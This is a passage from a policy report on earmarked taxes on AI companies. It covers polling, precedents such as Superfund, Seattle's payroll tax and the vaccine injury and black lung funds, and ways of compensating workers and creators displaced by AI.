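| Who ran or commissioned the poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Families Power, June | 2,511 working-class registered voters | Taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, to help workers | 69% in favour |
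| Verasight, June | 1,000 adults | Seven ideas, of which people could choose any number | 39.9% chose a tax paid out as a dividend |
| Data for Progress, July | Voters | A tax on AI companies, with different uses | 59% to 74% in favour |
| CSAIP with Blue Rose Research, August | 56,000 Americans | 79 economic policies, after arguments for and against | 61 had more support than opposition |

Working Families Power is an advocacy group allied with a left-wing party. According to The New Republic, it surveyed extra people in closely fought districts and defined "working class" by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. The group could fairly call the tax popular, since 69% of respondents supported it, but it was the least popular idea in the poll, as Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* pointed out.

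Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a poll that the company paid for itself. The most popular option said the government would "redistribute those tax revenues using an AI dividend payment to all Americans". It finished narrowly ahead of free retraining, which 37.3% chose. People tick fewer boxes in a list than they approve of when asked about each idea separately, so the roughly 60% who didn't choose the dividend were not necessarily opposed to it. The option also combined the tax and the dividend, so anyone who wanted only one of them had no good answer.

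*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports the largest survey. It was published by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops policies for spreading the gains from AI. Respondents read a one-sentence argument on each side and then chose one, with no "don't know" option. The results are net figures, so 55% in favour and 45% against would count as +10. Training and other labour market policies did clearly better than tax policies. CSAIP acknowledges that its method does not test the effect of a long campaign by the companies that would pay.

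Its polling partner, Blue Rose Research, ran an earlier AI survey whose last slide identified the message that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF attacked that survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). ITIF opposes taxing AI compute, so it has its own reason to doubt the results, but its complaint about the slide is reasonable because a survey designed to find winning messages will tend to find popular wording.

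Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, came closest to testing an earmark. It kept the tax on AI companies the same and changed its purpose:

- 74% supported it for retraining displaced workers;
- 74% supported it for a job creation programme;
- 70% supported it for larger unemployment benefits;
- 59% supported it for a universal basic income.

The 15-point gap in support between funding jobs and funding a basic income suggests that the purpose matters. This is consistent with the carbon studies, in which equal payments to everyone did relatively badly. But none of the four versions sent the money to the general fund, so the poll can't show whether earmarking itself raised support. The 64% support for new AI and technology taxes that Ramzanali cited can't be used as the comparison, because it came from a different poll of different voters.

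None of these polls isolates the effect of earmarking. A pollster could measure it cheaply by dividing respondents at random into three groups and asking whether they support a 3% tax on AI revenue. The first group would read that the money goes to the general fund, the second that it goes to displaced workers, and the third that it goes to testing AI models. The difference in support between the first group and each of the others would be the effect of that earmark.

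Other research suggests that voters care at least as much about who pays. PsyPost described a study in which support for public pre-kindergarten fell by nearly 30 points when the question said taxes would rise at every income level, while proposals that taxed only incomes above $1 million kept majority support. Most voters would similarly see a tax on AI companies as one that someone else pays.

Support for cash payments varies between polls. JUST Capital, which studies public views of business, found that 65% of Americans, including 62% of Republicans, wanted everyone to benefit directly from the wealth AI companies create. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. In a survey of 24 countries, Busemeyer and colleagues found that workers who feared losing their jobs to technology preferred unemployment benefits and taxes on robots and technology companies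 over retraining. These workers might therefore prefer Kelly's higher benefits to Warner's training fund.

### Why a government might bind its successor

A government can have a reason to earmark a tax even if voters don't care whether it does. In *Political Uncertainty and the Earmarking of Environmental Taxes* (2000), Craig Brett and Michael Keen argue that a government that may lose office can use earmarking to limit how its rivals would spend the revenue.

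Suppose a government values each dollar spent on a jobs programme at $2. Without an earmark, it could move the dollar to something more useful as conditions changed, which it values at $2.20. But its rivals would spend the dollar on something it values at only 50 cents. If *p* is the government's chance of staying in office, each dollar is worth:

- 2.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) without an earmark;
- 2 with an earmark that nobody can remove.

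The earmark is better for a government whenever its probability of re-election, *p*, is below about 88%. Even a government that is fairly confident of re-election would give up some flexibility so that it can control what happens if it loses.

This depends on the earmark surviving. If the rivals would repeal it as soon as they took office, each dollar is worth 2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). That is less than the value without an earmark, because the earmark would restrict only the government that created it.

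Laura Marsiliani and Thomas Renström argue in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy* (2000) that earmarking can make a government's tax policy credible. A government may promise one tax rate and then prefer another after people have invested, and people who expect this won't believe the promise. Earmarking can help because it changes what the government gains by breaking its promise.

An AI company might worry that a small tax will rise after the company has built data centres it can't move. Suppose Congress sets a 0.06% tax to fund a testing institute. If only the institute can spend the revenue, Congress gains little by raising the rate to 3%, so the company can be more confident that the tax will stay small. An earmark for unemployment benefits is less reassuring, since Congress could easily find a use for more money.

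### Patashnik on why some trust funds hold

Congress can rewrite almost any trust fund. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what makes Congress reluctant to do so. The promise behind a fund is strongest when the people who benefit have paid for it and planned their lives around it.

Social Security, the public pension system, has both strengths because workers pay a tax for it throughout their careers and count on the pension when deciding how much to save. Franklin Roosevelt, who signed it into law, said that because of those taxes "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

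A fund is politically weaker when one group pays and another benefits. The payers have reason to fight the tax, and the people who benefit can't say they have already paid for what they receive. General revenue sharing, a fund that gave federal money to states and cities from 1972, had no tax of its own. Congress ended it in 1986 to reduce the deficit.

An earmarked tax can last for decades without delivering what it was meant to pay for. From 1983, customers of US nuclear power plants paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a permanent place to store nuclear waste. The government never opened one. It stopped charging the fee in 2014 after a court ruling, with more than $30 billion still on the fund's books.

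### The toxic-site taxes lapse and return

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up toxic sites, and paid for it mainly with taxes on crude oil and chemicals. In 1986 it added a small tax on large companies' income. All of these taxes expired at the end of 1995 because Congress didn't renew them, so the companies that paid them didn't need a repeal.

The fund had spent its remaining tax money by 2003. General revenue kept the clean-ups going, but at a lower level. The Government Accountability Office found that yearly funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, in constant prices. The sites were still dangerous, but the people living near them were scattered around the country and had less influence than the chemical and oil industries.

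The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at twice its old rates, and the oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel. Officials forecast that the two taxes would raise roughly $26 billion over ten years. In 2024 Congress used the new money as a reason to cut the programme's ordinary funding from about $1.3 billion to about $540 million. A maintenance-of-effort rule would prevent new tax money from replacing ordinary funding in this way.

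The chemical tax expires at the end of 2031 unless its supporters pass another law to keep it, while the oil tax rises with inflation and has no end date, so opponents would have to pass a law to end it.

### The fuel tax survives but shrinks

Federal fuel taxes have gone into a highway trust fund since 1956. The fund fits Patashnik's description of a strong one, because drivers pay for roads they use, and state governments and construction companies plan years of work around the money. In 1993 Congress raised the petrol tax by 4.3 cents a gallon to reduce the deficit, but four years later it redirected that money to the highway fund.

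Congress has not raised the federal gasoline tax, which is earmarked mainly for roads, since 1993. The rate is still 18.4 cents a gallon, but prices have more than doubled, so it would have to be over 40 cents to buy as much as it did then. Cars also use less fuel, so the tax raises less per mile driven. Rather than raise the tax or cut road spending, Congress has moved about $275 billion from elsewhere in the federal budget into the Highway Trust Fund since 2008.

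The earmark has lasted, and no Congress has seriously threatened to stop reserving the tax for transport. But lawmakers have still been unwilling to raise the tax, and taxpayers who rarely drive now help pay for the roads.

### Britain repeals a health levy

In September 2021, Boris Johnson's government announced a Health and Social Care Levy of 1.25% on earnings, to raise about £12 billion a year. Parliament passed it in October. Workers and employers began paying through higher National Insurance, Britain's payroll tax, in April 2022, and the levy was due to appear separately on payslips a year later.

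The UK's Health and Social Care Levy never took effect as a separate tax. Liz Truss replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister in September 2022. Parliament repealed the levy that October, about a year after passing it, and her government reversed the related increase in National Insurance from November. The earmark was meant to outlast an election, but it ended after a change of leader within the same party.

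The government said it would use general taxation to keep health and care funding at the same level, so patients had little reason to defend the levy. The levy was also too new for anyone to have built plans around it, and workers paid the tax long before they could see any improvement in social care.

### Seattle keeps the tax and loosens the plan

Seattle has tried twice to tax its largest employers for a stated purpose. In May 2018 the city council unanimously approved a tax of $275 a year per employee, which would have raised about $47 million for housing and homelessness services. Amazon and other companies funded a campaign to overturn it by referendum. The council repealed the tax in June, before anyone had paid it.

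Two years later, during the pandemic, the council passed a payroll tax called JumpStart, and this one survived. Starting in 2021, companies with payrolls of at least $7 million paid 0.7% to 2.4% on the pay of employees earning $150,000 or more. A company with mostly low-paid staff owed little or nothing, so fewer businesses had a reason to join Amazon in opposing the tax. The Seattle chamber of commerce sued and lost.

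The council also adopted a spending plan:

| Purpose | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Affordable housing | 62% |
| Small businesses and the local economy | 15% |
| Climate projects | 9% |
| Community-led development in poorer areas | 9% |
| Administration | 5% |

The tax raised about $250 million in its first year, more than the city had expected, and even more later. The rest of the city's budget had a growing deficit, and from the beginning the council let some of the tax money cover it, at first as a temporary exception. Voters elected a more business-friendly council in 2023, and in late 2024 it permanently removed the limits on how the money could be spent. The 2025 budget moved about $287 million of payroll tax money into the city's general budget.

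Brett and Keen's argument would lead us to expect the earlier council to try to bind the later one, and it did. But any council could change the plan with an ordinary vote, so the plan lasted only until a different majority needed the money. The tax's success probably made councillors more likely to divert the revenue, because if it had raised only $50 million, it could have closed little of the deficit.

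Seattle's voters were still willing to approve another earmarked tax. In February 2025 they chose between two ways to pay for a new public housing developer. One was a new 5% tax on employers for pay above $1 million, and the other, which Amazon and Microsoft supported, would have used existing JumpStart money. About 63% of those who chose between them preferred the new tax. They may have cared about who paid, or doubted that the JumpStart money would keep going to the purposes the council had set.

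### Washington State's surcharge for education

Washington State taxed large technology companies with the support of some of them. In 2019 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Ana Mari Cauce, the president of the University of Washington, publicly proposed raising business taxes to fund higher education. The legislature created surcharges later that year and reserved the money for colleges, student grants and training. Much of the money helps students from low- and middle-income families pay for college.

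The legislature simplified the charges in 2020. Computing companies with more than $25 billion in worldwide revenue had to pay an extra 1.22% on certain receipts, up to $9 million a year for each corporate group. In 2025 the legislature raised the rate to 7.5% and the limit to $75 million, starting in January 2026. A company with $1 billion in taxable receipts now owes $75 million, up from $9 million under the old limit.

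Microsoft hires many of the people this money trains, so it benefits from some of what it pays, much as drivers benefit from a fuel tax. Students also plan around the grants, and colleges plan around those students. The limit on the charge helped too, because a company that could owe at most $9 million had little reason to spend heavily on fighting it. Companies accepted the tax at $9 million, but it may be harder to defend at $75 million, and it is too early to know whether they will keep accepting the higher charge.

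### Maryland's advertising tax goes to court

Maryland was the first state to tax digital advertising. Its governor, Larry Hogan, vetoed the bill, but the legislature overrode him in February 2021. Companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue pay between 2.5% and 10% of what they earn from digital advertising in Maryland, with the highest rate for those above $15 billion. The state expected up to $250 million a year for its plan to improve public schools, but early receipts fell well short of that.

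Technology companies and business groups have challenged Maryland's digital advertising tax since before it began. A county judge struck it down in October 2022. The state's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies should have gone through the tax authorities first, and it didn't decide whether the tax was lawful. One of the main objections is that federal law forbids states to single out electronic commerce for special taxes, and Maryland doesn't charge this tax on newspaper or billboard advertising.

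The law also banned companies from listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that this ban violated freedom of speech. The ban was strange for an earmarked tax, since Buchanan's case for earmarking depends on people seeing what each service costs.

Schools need to pay teachers while these cases continue, and the state may have to refund the money if it loses. A small agency could save most of its revenue until the cases ended, but that would delay the work the tax was meant to fund. A state token tax would risk a similar lawsuit if it taxed an AI tool for work that a person could sell untaxed. A federal token tax wouldn't have that problem, because the limits Congress sets on states don't bind Congress itself.

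### What the surviving taxes share

A tax, its earmark and the spending it funds can end separately. Britain continued the spending after dropping the tax, and Seattle removed the earmark but kept the tax. The next table compares features that may explain the results.

| Tax | Do the payers benefit? | Could it end without a vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund taxes | Very little | Yes, in 1995 | Lapsed for more than 26 years |
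| Highway fuel tax | Yes | Yes, but Congress keeps renewing it | Lasted, but lost value |
| British health levy | Partly, and later | No | Repealed in about a year |
| Seattle payroll tax | Very little | No | Tax lasted, earmark didn't |
| Washington State surcharge | Yes, through trained workers | No | Lasted and grew |
| Maryland advertising tax | Very little | No | Lasted so far, still in dispute |

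Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the two taxes that have kept their revenue and purpose with the least trouble are the ones whose payers benefit. Both also have organised recipients who notice quickly when the money stops. Having no end date helps, though it didn't help the British levy.

Voter approval can also protect the money. Californians approved the cigarette tax for young children's programmes in 1998, so the legislature couldn't redirect the revenue on its own. In 2000 tobacco sellers asked voters to repeal the tax, and 72% refused. In 2009, during a budget crisis, the legislature asked voters to let it use some of the money for other programmes, and about two thirds refused.

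Some features that win votes for a tax also make it less likely to last. People like taxes that somebody else pays, but a payer who gets nothing back will keep trying to end the tax. An expiry date raised support in the Mexican experiment, but the Superfund taxes ended because they had one. A legislature could reassure sceptical voters by requiring a public review every five years, while letting the tax continue unless legislators vote to change it.

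### The AI proposals

Casar's bill has the same weakness as Superfund. AI companies would pay for public jobs and get little in return, so they would have a permanent reason to oppose the tax. The tax's best defenders would be the states, cities and nonprofits that received the grants. They would soon depend on the money, as state highway departments depend on the fuel tax, but only if the agency hired enough people in enough places before Congress became less supportive.

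Kelly's higher unemployment benefits would create a promise that workers could rely on but hadn't paid for. A small contribution from workers would strengthen their claim to the benefits. At 0.1% of pay, someone earning $60,000 would contribute $60 a year. But the contribution would make the plan less popular, judging by how quickly support falls when everybody's taxes rise, and there would be little point in charging workers for damage their employers and AI companies had caused. It would be worth adding only if Congress regarded the benefits as permanent.

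Weinberg's lockbox looks more like the nuclear waste fund. If Congress collects the money before deciding how to use it, the tax has no recipients to defend it. Even a modest programme from the first year would give the fund some defenders.

Sanders's fund would be harder to undo than a yearly tax. Once the government owned half of each company, undoing the fund would mean giving the shares back, which would look like a huge gift to investors. But Congress could still change what it spent the money on.

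A charge for oversight and shared safety research comes closest to Washington State's surcharge. Developers could benefit from tests that reassure their customers and from research they can all use. The sums are also small, so fighting the charge might not be worth the lost goodwill. But a strict regulator could give developers a reason to attack its funding.

### Prospects in the new Congress

All the federal bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will control the committees that write tax law. Wyden is in line to lead the Senate Finance Committee, which should help his tax on data centres. Tax bills have to start in the House of Representatives, where Casar and Salinas already sit, but Kelly, Sanders and Warner will need allies there.

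The larger obstacle is President Trump, who can veto any of these taxes until his term ends in January 2029. A procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the president can still veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, similarly judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but still needed Trump's signature.

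A fee for federal oversight probably has a better chance of passing than a tax for public jobs. Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a registration fee in the FRONTIER Act, and the companies would be paying for a service many of them say they want. Any deal might end state charges like New York's, so supporters of state oversight would have to decide whether the federal fee was worth losing those charges.

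A large levy for workers is more likely to become law after 2028, unless unemployment rises sharply before then. Democrats can still use the next two years to hold hearings, get official revenue estimates and settle details that the 2026 bills left open. If they passed a tax through reconciliation, a later majority could repeal it the same way. Reconciliation also makes it hard to include rules that don't directly affect the budget, so the bill might have to omit some of Casar's conditions for the jobs.

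States can act sooner. Tom Steyer's campaign promised to put his token tax for California to the voters. A ballot measure could protect the fund from the legislature, as voters protected the cigarette tax. It would still need rules on when the fund could spend its money, and would have to survive the sort of lawsuit Maryland has been fighting since 2021.

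## Whether the money can reach those AI has harmed

A fund that compensates people for a harm needs payers who had some part in causing it and a way to identify the people who suffered it. A levy on AI sales meets the first need fairly well. Every seller pays into a common pool, so nobody has to work out whose model replaced a particular clerk. Identifying the clerk is much harder, because a job lost to AI is usually hard to distinguish from one lost for other reasons.

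### Three hard cases

Suppose a company lays off 100 people and says AI is the reason. Its sales were already falling, and it would have laid off 80 people anyway. AI therefore caused 20 of the layoffs, but nobody can say which 20. If claimants have to show that AI was more likely than not the cause, all 100 claims fail, because each person has only a 20% chance of being one of the 20. If AI had caused 60 of the layoffs, all 100 claims would succeed, including those of the 40 people who would have lost their jobs without it.

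The fund could instead pay everyone 20% of the full amount. If full compensation were 26 weeks of average unemployment benefits, about $12,800, each worker would get $2,560. The fund would spend the right total, but the 20 people AI had put out of work would get a fifth of what they had lost.

A graduate whom nobody hires has even less evidence of harm from AI than a laid-off worker, since there is no layoff to investigate. Suppose employers who normally hire 1,000 graduates hire only 700 because AI does some of the work, and 5,000 people apply. Of the 4,300 they reject, 300 would otherwise have had a job, so each rejected applicant has about a 7% chance of being one of them. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't help these graduates, because it depends on past earnings.

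A freelance translator may keep all her clients and still lose a third of her income if her rate per word falls and the same work earns $40,000 instead of $60,000. Her tax return would show the loss but not the reason, which could be AI, new competitors or a client's smaller budget. Official statistics would still count her as employed.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Starting in 1962, the United States offered cash and retraining to people who lost their jobs to imports, through a program called Trade Adjustment Assistance. Leibenluft (2026) examined the program's history with AI in mind in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

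The programme required a finding of cause, though it made that finding for a whole group of workers at once. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe the steps:

1. Somebody filed a petition on behalf of the workers at a company.
2. The Department of Labor investigated whether foreign competition had significantly caused the job losses.
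3. If it had, the department certified the group. This usually covered anyone who lost a job there from a year before the petition until two years after the decision.
4. The state got a list of names from the employer and invited those workers to apply for help.

In the example of the shrinking company, either all 100 workers would qualify or none would, depending on how the test is worded. Under the 1974 law, imports had to be an important cause but could matter less than other causes. In 1981 Congress voted for a stricter test, in which imports had to matter at least as much as any other cause, according to the Cato Institute. AI caused 20 of the 100 layoffs and falling sales caused 80, so AI might pass the first test but would fail the second.

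Officials' attitudes also mattered. For more than six years after the programme began, they approved none of the 26 applications they received. Leibenluft reports that they approved 81% in 1980 but less than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. People were still losing their jobs to imports when the approval rate fell.

Trade Adjustment Assistance has served more than 5 million people since 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Only about half of the workers in certified groups received a significant service, such as training or extended cash payments. That figure leaves out people whose petition failed or whose group never filed one. The programme also excluded people in service jobs until 2009, and an AI fund with the same rule would miss most office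 workers.

### Did the help raise earnings?

D'Amico and Schochet compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but weren't eligible for the programme. Participants earned less for the first two years, largely because many were in training. In the fourth year they earned $3,300 less than one group of claimants and about the same as another. Their total income over the four years was lower, even with the extra payments.

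In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen took this as further evidence that the programme didn't work. But D'Amico and Schochet had warned that four years might be too short to judge long courses, and that many trainees had started looking for work during a severe recession, whereas the comparison group had mostly gone back to work before it.

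A later Census Bureau working paper, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed 300,000 workers and reached a better result. Cases went to the department's investigators almost at random, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Comparing workers on that basis, the paper found that approval raised earnings by a total of $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Training seemed to account for the lasting part of the gain.

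This is the stronger study, because workers got a lenient or strict investigator by luck, regardless of how employable they were. Its results apply mostly to borderline claims, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. The programme evidently helped the people who made these claims. The same evidence also points to a problem with having an AI fund investigate causes, since two workers with equally good claims could get different decisions.

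Congress let the programme lapse, and the U.S. Department of Labor has accepted no new petitions since 1 July 2022.

### A published table for vaccine injuries

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program avoids much of the argument about cause by settling it in advance. A government table lists each covered vaccine, the injuries associated with it and how soon each injury should appear. If a claimant's injury is on the table and began within the stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can prove another cause. Claimants whose injuries aren't listed need a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

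The US vaccine injury program pays its awards from a tax of 75 cents on each vaccine dose. People can receive an award without showing that the manufacturer was at fault, and in return the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Claimants can reject an award and sue, but the law limits what they can sue for.

The programme had decided 14,970 of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 by August 2026 and paid 11,050 of them, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that helps run it. About 60% of the awards came from settlements in which the government didn't accept that the vaccine was responsible. A court had to rule for the claimant in fewer than 5% of the paid cases. The programme therefore compensates many more of the people harmed by vaccines, but also pays some whom vaccines didn't harm.

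Another federal programme has stricter rules and has found few claims eligible. People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine or treatment injured them have to use the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which generally requires strong scientific evidence that the product directly caused the injury. By June 2026 it had found only 109 of 7,407 decided COVID claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

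The standard of proof explains only some of the rejections. Of the 7,298 rejected claims, 2,944 lacked medical records and 2,633 missed the one-year deadline, while 1,457 failed because of the evidence or because the claimant had no covered injury. An AI fund with a short deadline would also have claimants who missed it, since a worker may not learn until much later that her former employer automated her job.

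### A table for jobs

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, proposed something similar for automation. The Department of Labor would keep a list of affected occupations and certify job losses using that list and information about the particular layoff. In an AI version, officials might presume that AI caused a call-centre worker's job loss if it happened within two years of her employer installing an AI system.

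Using such a list would be quick, but the fund would pay many people whose jobs AI didn't take. Suppose 10,000 people in an occupation lose their jobs in a normal year, and AI raises this to 16,000. Nobody can tell which 6,000 lost their jobs because of AI, so the fund pays all 16,000, and 62.5% of its money goes to people who would have lost their jobs anyway. These people need help too, but paying them makes the fund much more expensive. Their share falls as AI takes more jobs. If 40,000 people lost their jobs, it would be a quarter.

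Vaccines suit this approach better than jobs do, for two reasons:

- **Records.** A clinic writes down the date of a vaccination, whereas employers rarely record the day AI began doing part of somebody's job.
- **Numbers.** The vaccine programme has paid about two claims for every million doses, so a small tax is enough. A wave of layoffs could produce claims from a large share of an occupation at once.

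The list would also attract lobbying. In 2017 the health secretary added shoulder injuries from badly given injections to the vaccine table. In January 2021 the health department published a rule to remove them, but later cancelled it. An administration that thought AI was creating more jobs than it destroyed could shorten the list of occupations in the same way. Requiring the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add an occupation whenever layoffs passed a published threshold would make this harder.

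Even with a table, a vaccine claim takes two to three years on average to decide. That is far too slow for someone who has just lost a job, since the average claim for unemployment benefits lasts about 16 weeks. Lawyers' fees and costs also took about 31% of what the vaccine fund paid out in the 2025 financial year. A job fund should let claimants apply with payroll records they already have, and hold hearings only for disputes.

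### When no responsible employer can be found

A coal miner disabled by black lung disease normally receives benefits from the company that most recently employed him, or from its insurer. If the government can't identify a responsible company, or the company doesn't pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which is financed by a tax on coal, pays instead. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that in 2025 the fund paid 8,939 beneficiaries and companies paid 6,767.

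The black lung fund can pay miners when no coal company is left to do so, and a similar AI fund could help workers after the company that sold the AI had gone bankrupt. But miners still have to prove that they have the disease, that it contributes substantially to their total disability and that coal mining at least partly caused it. Doctors can look for black lung on an X-ray, but there is no comparable test for whether a translator lost a contract because of AI.

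Companies often contest the claims they would have to pay. *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Department of Labor takes a median of 0.7 years to make its first decision on a black lung claim, and that 40% of the claims it approves are then appealed, usually by the company. The fund generally pays the miner in the meantime, but he may have to repay the money if the company wins. An AI company that paid a fixed percentage of its sales would owe the same amount whoever won, so it would not have this reason to fight individual claims, though it could still lobby for narrower rules.

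The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund is deeply in debt. Congress wanted the coal industry to pay for the fund's benefits, but the coal tax has never raised enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*. In 2008 the government forgave $6.4 billion of the debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion. Coal production then fell, and the tax couldn't cover payments on the remaining debt.

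For the 2027 financial year, the U.S. Department of Labor expects the fund to need $4.24 billion in short-term loans from the Treasury. Repaying earlier loans will take about $3.8 billion. The fund still owes money on the bonds from 2008. Interest will cost about $291 million, two and a half times the $115 million the fund expects to pay in benefits.

Bankruptcies made this worse. Auditors estimated, in testimony published by Tax Notes, that insolvent mining companies had passed more than $310 million of benefit costs to the fund since 2014. These companies had insured themselves but had not set aside enough to cover the claims. The Department of Labor began tightening its rules on self-insurance in 2020 but later halted the effort, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2024).

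A fund that paid displaced workers for six months would be much less likely to build up debts like these, because its obligations would end soon after its revenue fell. The danger would be greater if Congress promised to make up lost wages until retirement. Miners' benefits last for life and can pass to their survivors, so they can continue long after the taxed coal is gone.

### Helping people without asking why they lost their jobs

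Casar's H.R. 10044 would pay for job grants without requiring workers to prove that AI harmed them. A city could hire both a worker laid off by a shrinking company and a graduate without investigating either case. The grants wouldn't replace a freelance translator's lost income, however. She could get a public job, but only if she gave up some or all of her freelance work.

The bill achieves this coverage by not being closely tied to AI. Its tax rate follows overall unemployment, so the rate would barely change if AI severely harmed workers in a small occupation. Even if AI put 500,000 Americans out of work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Help might also be slow, because cities and charities would have to win grants before they could hire anyone.

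Better unemployment insurance for everyone would avoid arguments over what caused each job loss and reach people sooner, through offices that already exist. In 1973, President Nixon proposed phasing out Trade Adjustment Assistance and giving all unemployed workers more generous benefits instead. Covering everyone would cost much more than helping only those harmed by AI. Raising the average benefit to $750 a week for all 5.3 million people who claimed in 2025 would cost about $22 billion if they claimed for 16 weeks each. A 3% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about a fifth of that.

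The closest precedent for the translator is wage insurance, a part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, to a maximum of $10,000. With her $20,000 loss, the translator would reach the maximum after one year. A fund could calculate this from her tax returns, but it would also have to pay translators who had chosen to work less unless it checked how many hours they worked or what they charged per word.

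### Levies for creators

Writers and artists can claim that developers trained AI on their work without paying, and that AI now competes with them for customers. These two harms often fall on different people. A dead novelist has no customers to lose, but the estate could be owed money for training. A commercial translator may lose most of her income to AI although her clients own the copyright in everything she wrote for them.

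In 2026 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy of 1% to 1.5% of AI revenue in Europe. Every company that sold or ran AI models there commercially would pay, including American and Chinese ones. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to a central European fund for new creative work and the cultural sector. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on publicly available online material.

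That resembles the bargain in the vaccine programme, in which companies pay a tax and gain protection from lawsuits. A similar bargain is possible with creators because they may have a copyright claim to give up. A worker whose employer replaces her with AI usually has no claim against the AI company, so companies would not gain the same protection by paying a levy for displaced workers.

Mensch's fund wouldn't pay individual creators for their work, though ITPro notes that most creators consider such payment crucial. But splitting the money equally would give each creator little. If European AI revenue were €20 billion, the levy would raise €200 million to €300 million, or €100 to €150 each for two million creators. A fund could use the same money to commission thousands of new works, much as Britain's gambling levy pays for treatment instead of compensating each gambler. However, the artists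 who win commissions may not be the ones AI has harmed.

Mensch called his plan a starting point for discussion. In recommendations adopted the same month, the European Parliament opposed letting AI companies train on everything in return for a flat-rate payment. It wanted voluntary licences negotiated separately for each creative sector, payment for past use and a right for creators to refuse. The European Commission would have to propose legislation before the recommendations could become law.

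### Older levies and India's royalty

European countries have long used levies to pay creators for copying that nobody can trace. Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965, and most EU countries still charge them on devices or storage that people can use to copy music and films at home. Organisations that represent rights holders divide the money, mostly using sales, broadcasts and surveys to estimate whose work people copy. France reserves a quarter of its levy for cultural projects, so it combines individual payments with something like Mensch's fund.

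The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how closely the people who pay must be connected to the harm. In 2010 it accepted that a country could charge people who bought a device for private use without proof that they had copied anything, but not charge for equipment that businesses clearly bought for other purposes. In 2016 it rejected Spain's practice of compensating creators from its general budget, because that didn't ensure that the people who made private copies bore the cost. Spain brought back its levy the following year.

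By that reasoning, a levy on companies that train AI on creative work is a much more justifiable way to pay creators than a tax on all data centres. Home-copying levies also show how imprecisely the money can be divided. A popular singer's share is fairly easy to estimate, but an illustrator whose pictures appear on thousands of small websites could easily go unpaid.

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a more direct way to pay creators, through a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and creators couldn't refuse. Once a developer earned money from its AI, it would owe a royalty set as a share of revenue. A central body would collect the royalties and pass them on through copyright organisations. The committee published the proposal as a working paper for public comment, and India would have to change its copyright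 law to adopt it.

India's plan would give creators money that Mensch's fund wouldn't, but the central body would still need a rule for dividing it. Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to measure how much creative work a model uses or how it affects many scattered creators. They suggest taxing something easier to count, such as the number of human-made training samples. A government could also give tax credits to companies that pay creators. Basing the credit on the total amount paid would encourage large deals with publishers, while basing it on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments.

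Better records would make individual payments more practical. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The parties could identify the books because they had a list of the files. A bill from Representative Madeleine Dean and Senator Peter Welch would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out which of their works a developer had used for training (Steptoe, 2026). That would help an author prove that her work was used, but not that the model had reduced her sales.

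The table compares what each approach asks of the people it is meant to help.

| Approach | What they have to show | Time to a decision | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | That they belong to a group harmed by imports | 60 days under the 1974 law | Misses groups that don't apply or meet a strict official |
| Vaccine table | A listed injury at the right time | 2 to 3 years | Pays for some injuries vaccines didn't cause |
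| Black lung fund | A disabling disease that mining helped cause | 0.7 years, before appeals | Leaves some miners waiting years for a final answer |
| H.R. 10044 | Nothing about AI | No individual decision, but employers must win grants | Misses people who are still working for less |
| Mensch's cultural fund | Nothing about AI | Depends on the fund's grants | Pays artists AI may not have harmed |
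| India's royalty | That they own eligible work | Depends on the central body | Pays for use, whether or not income fell |

### Making employers report AI layoffs

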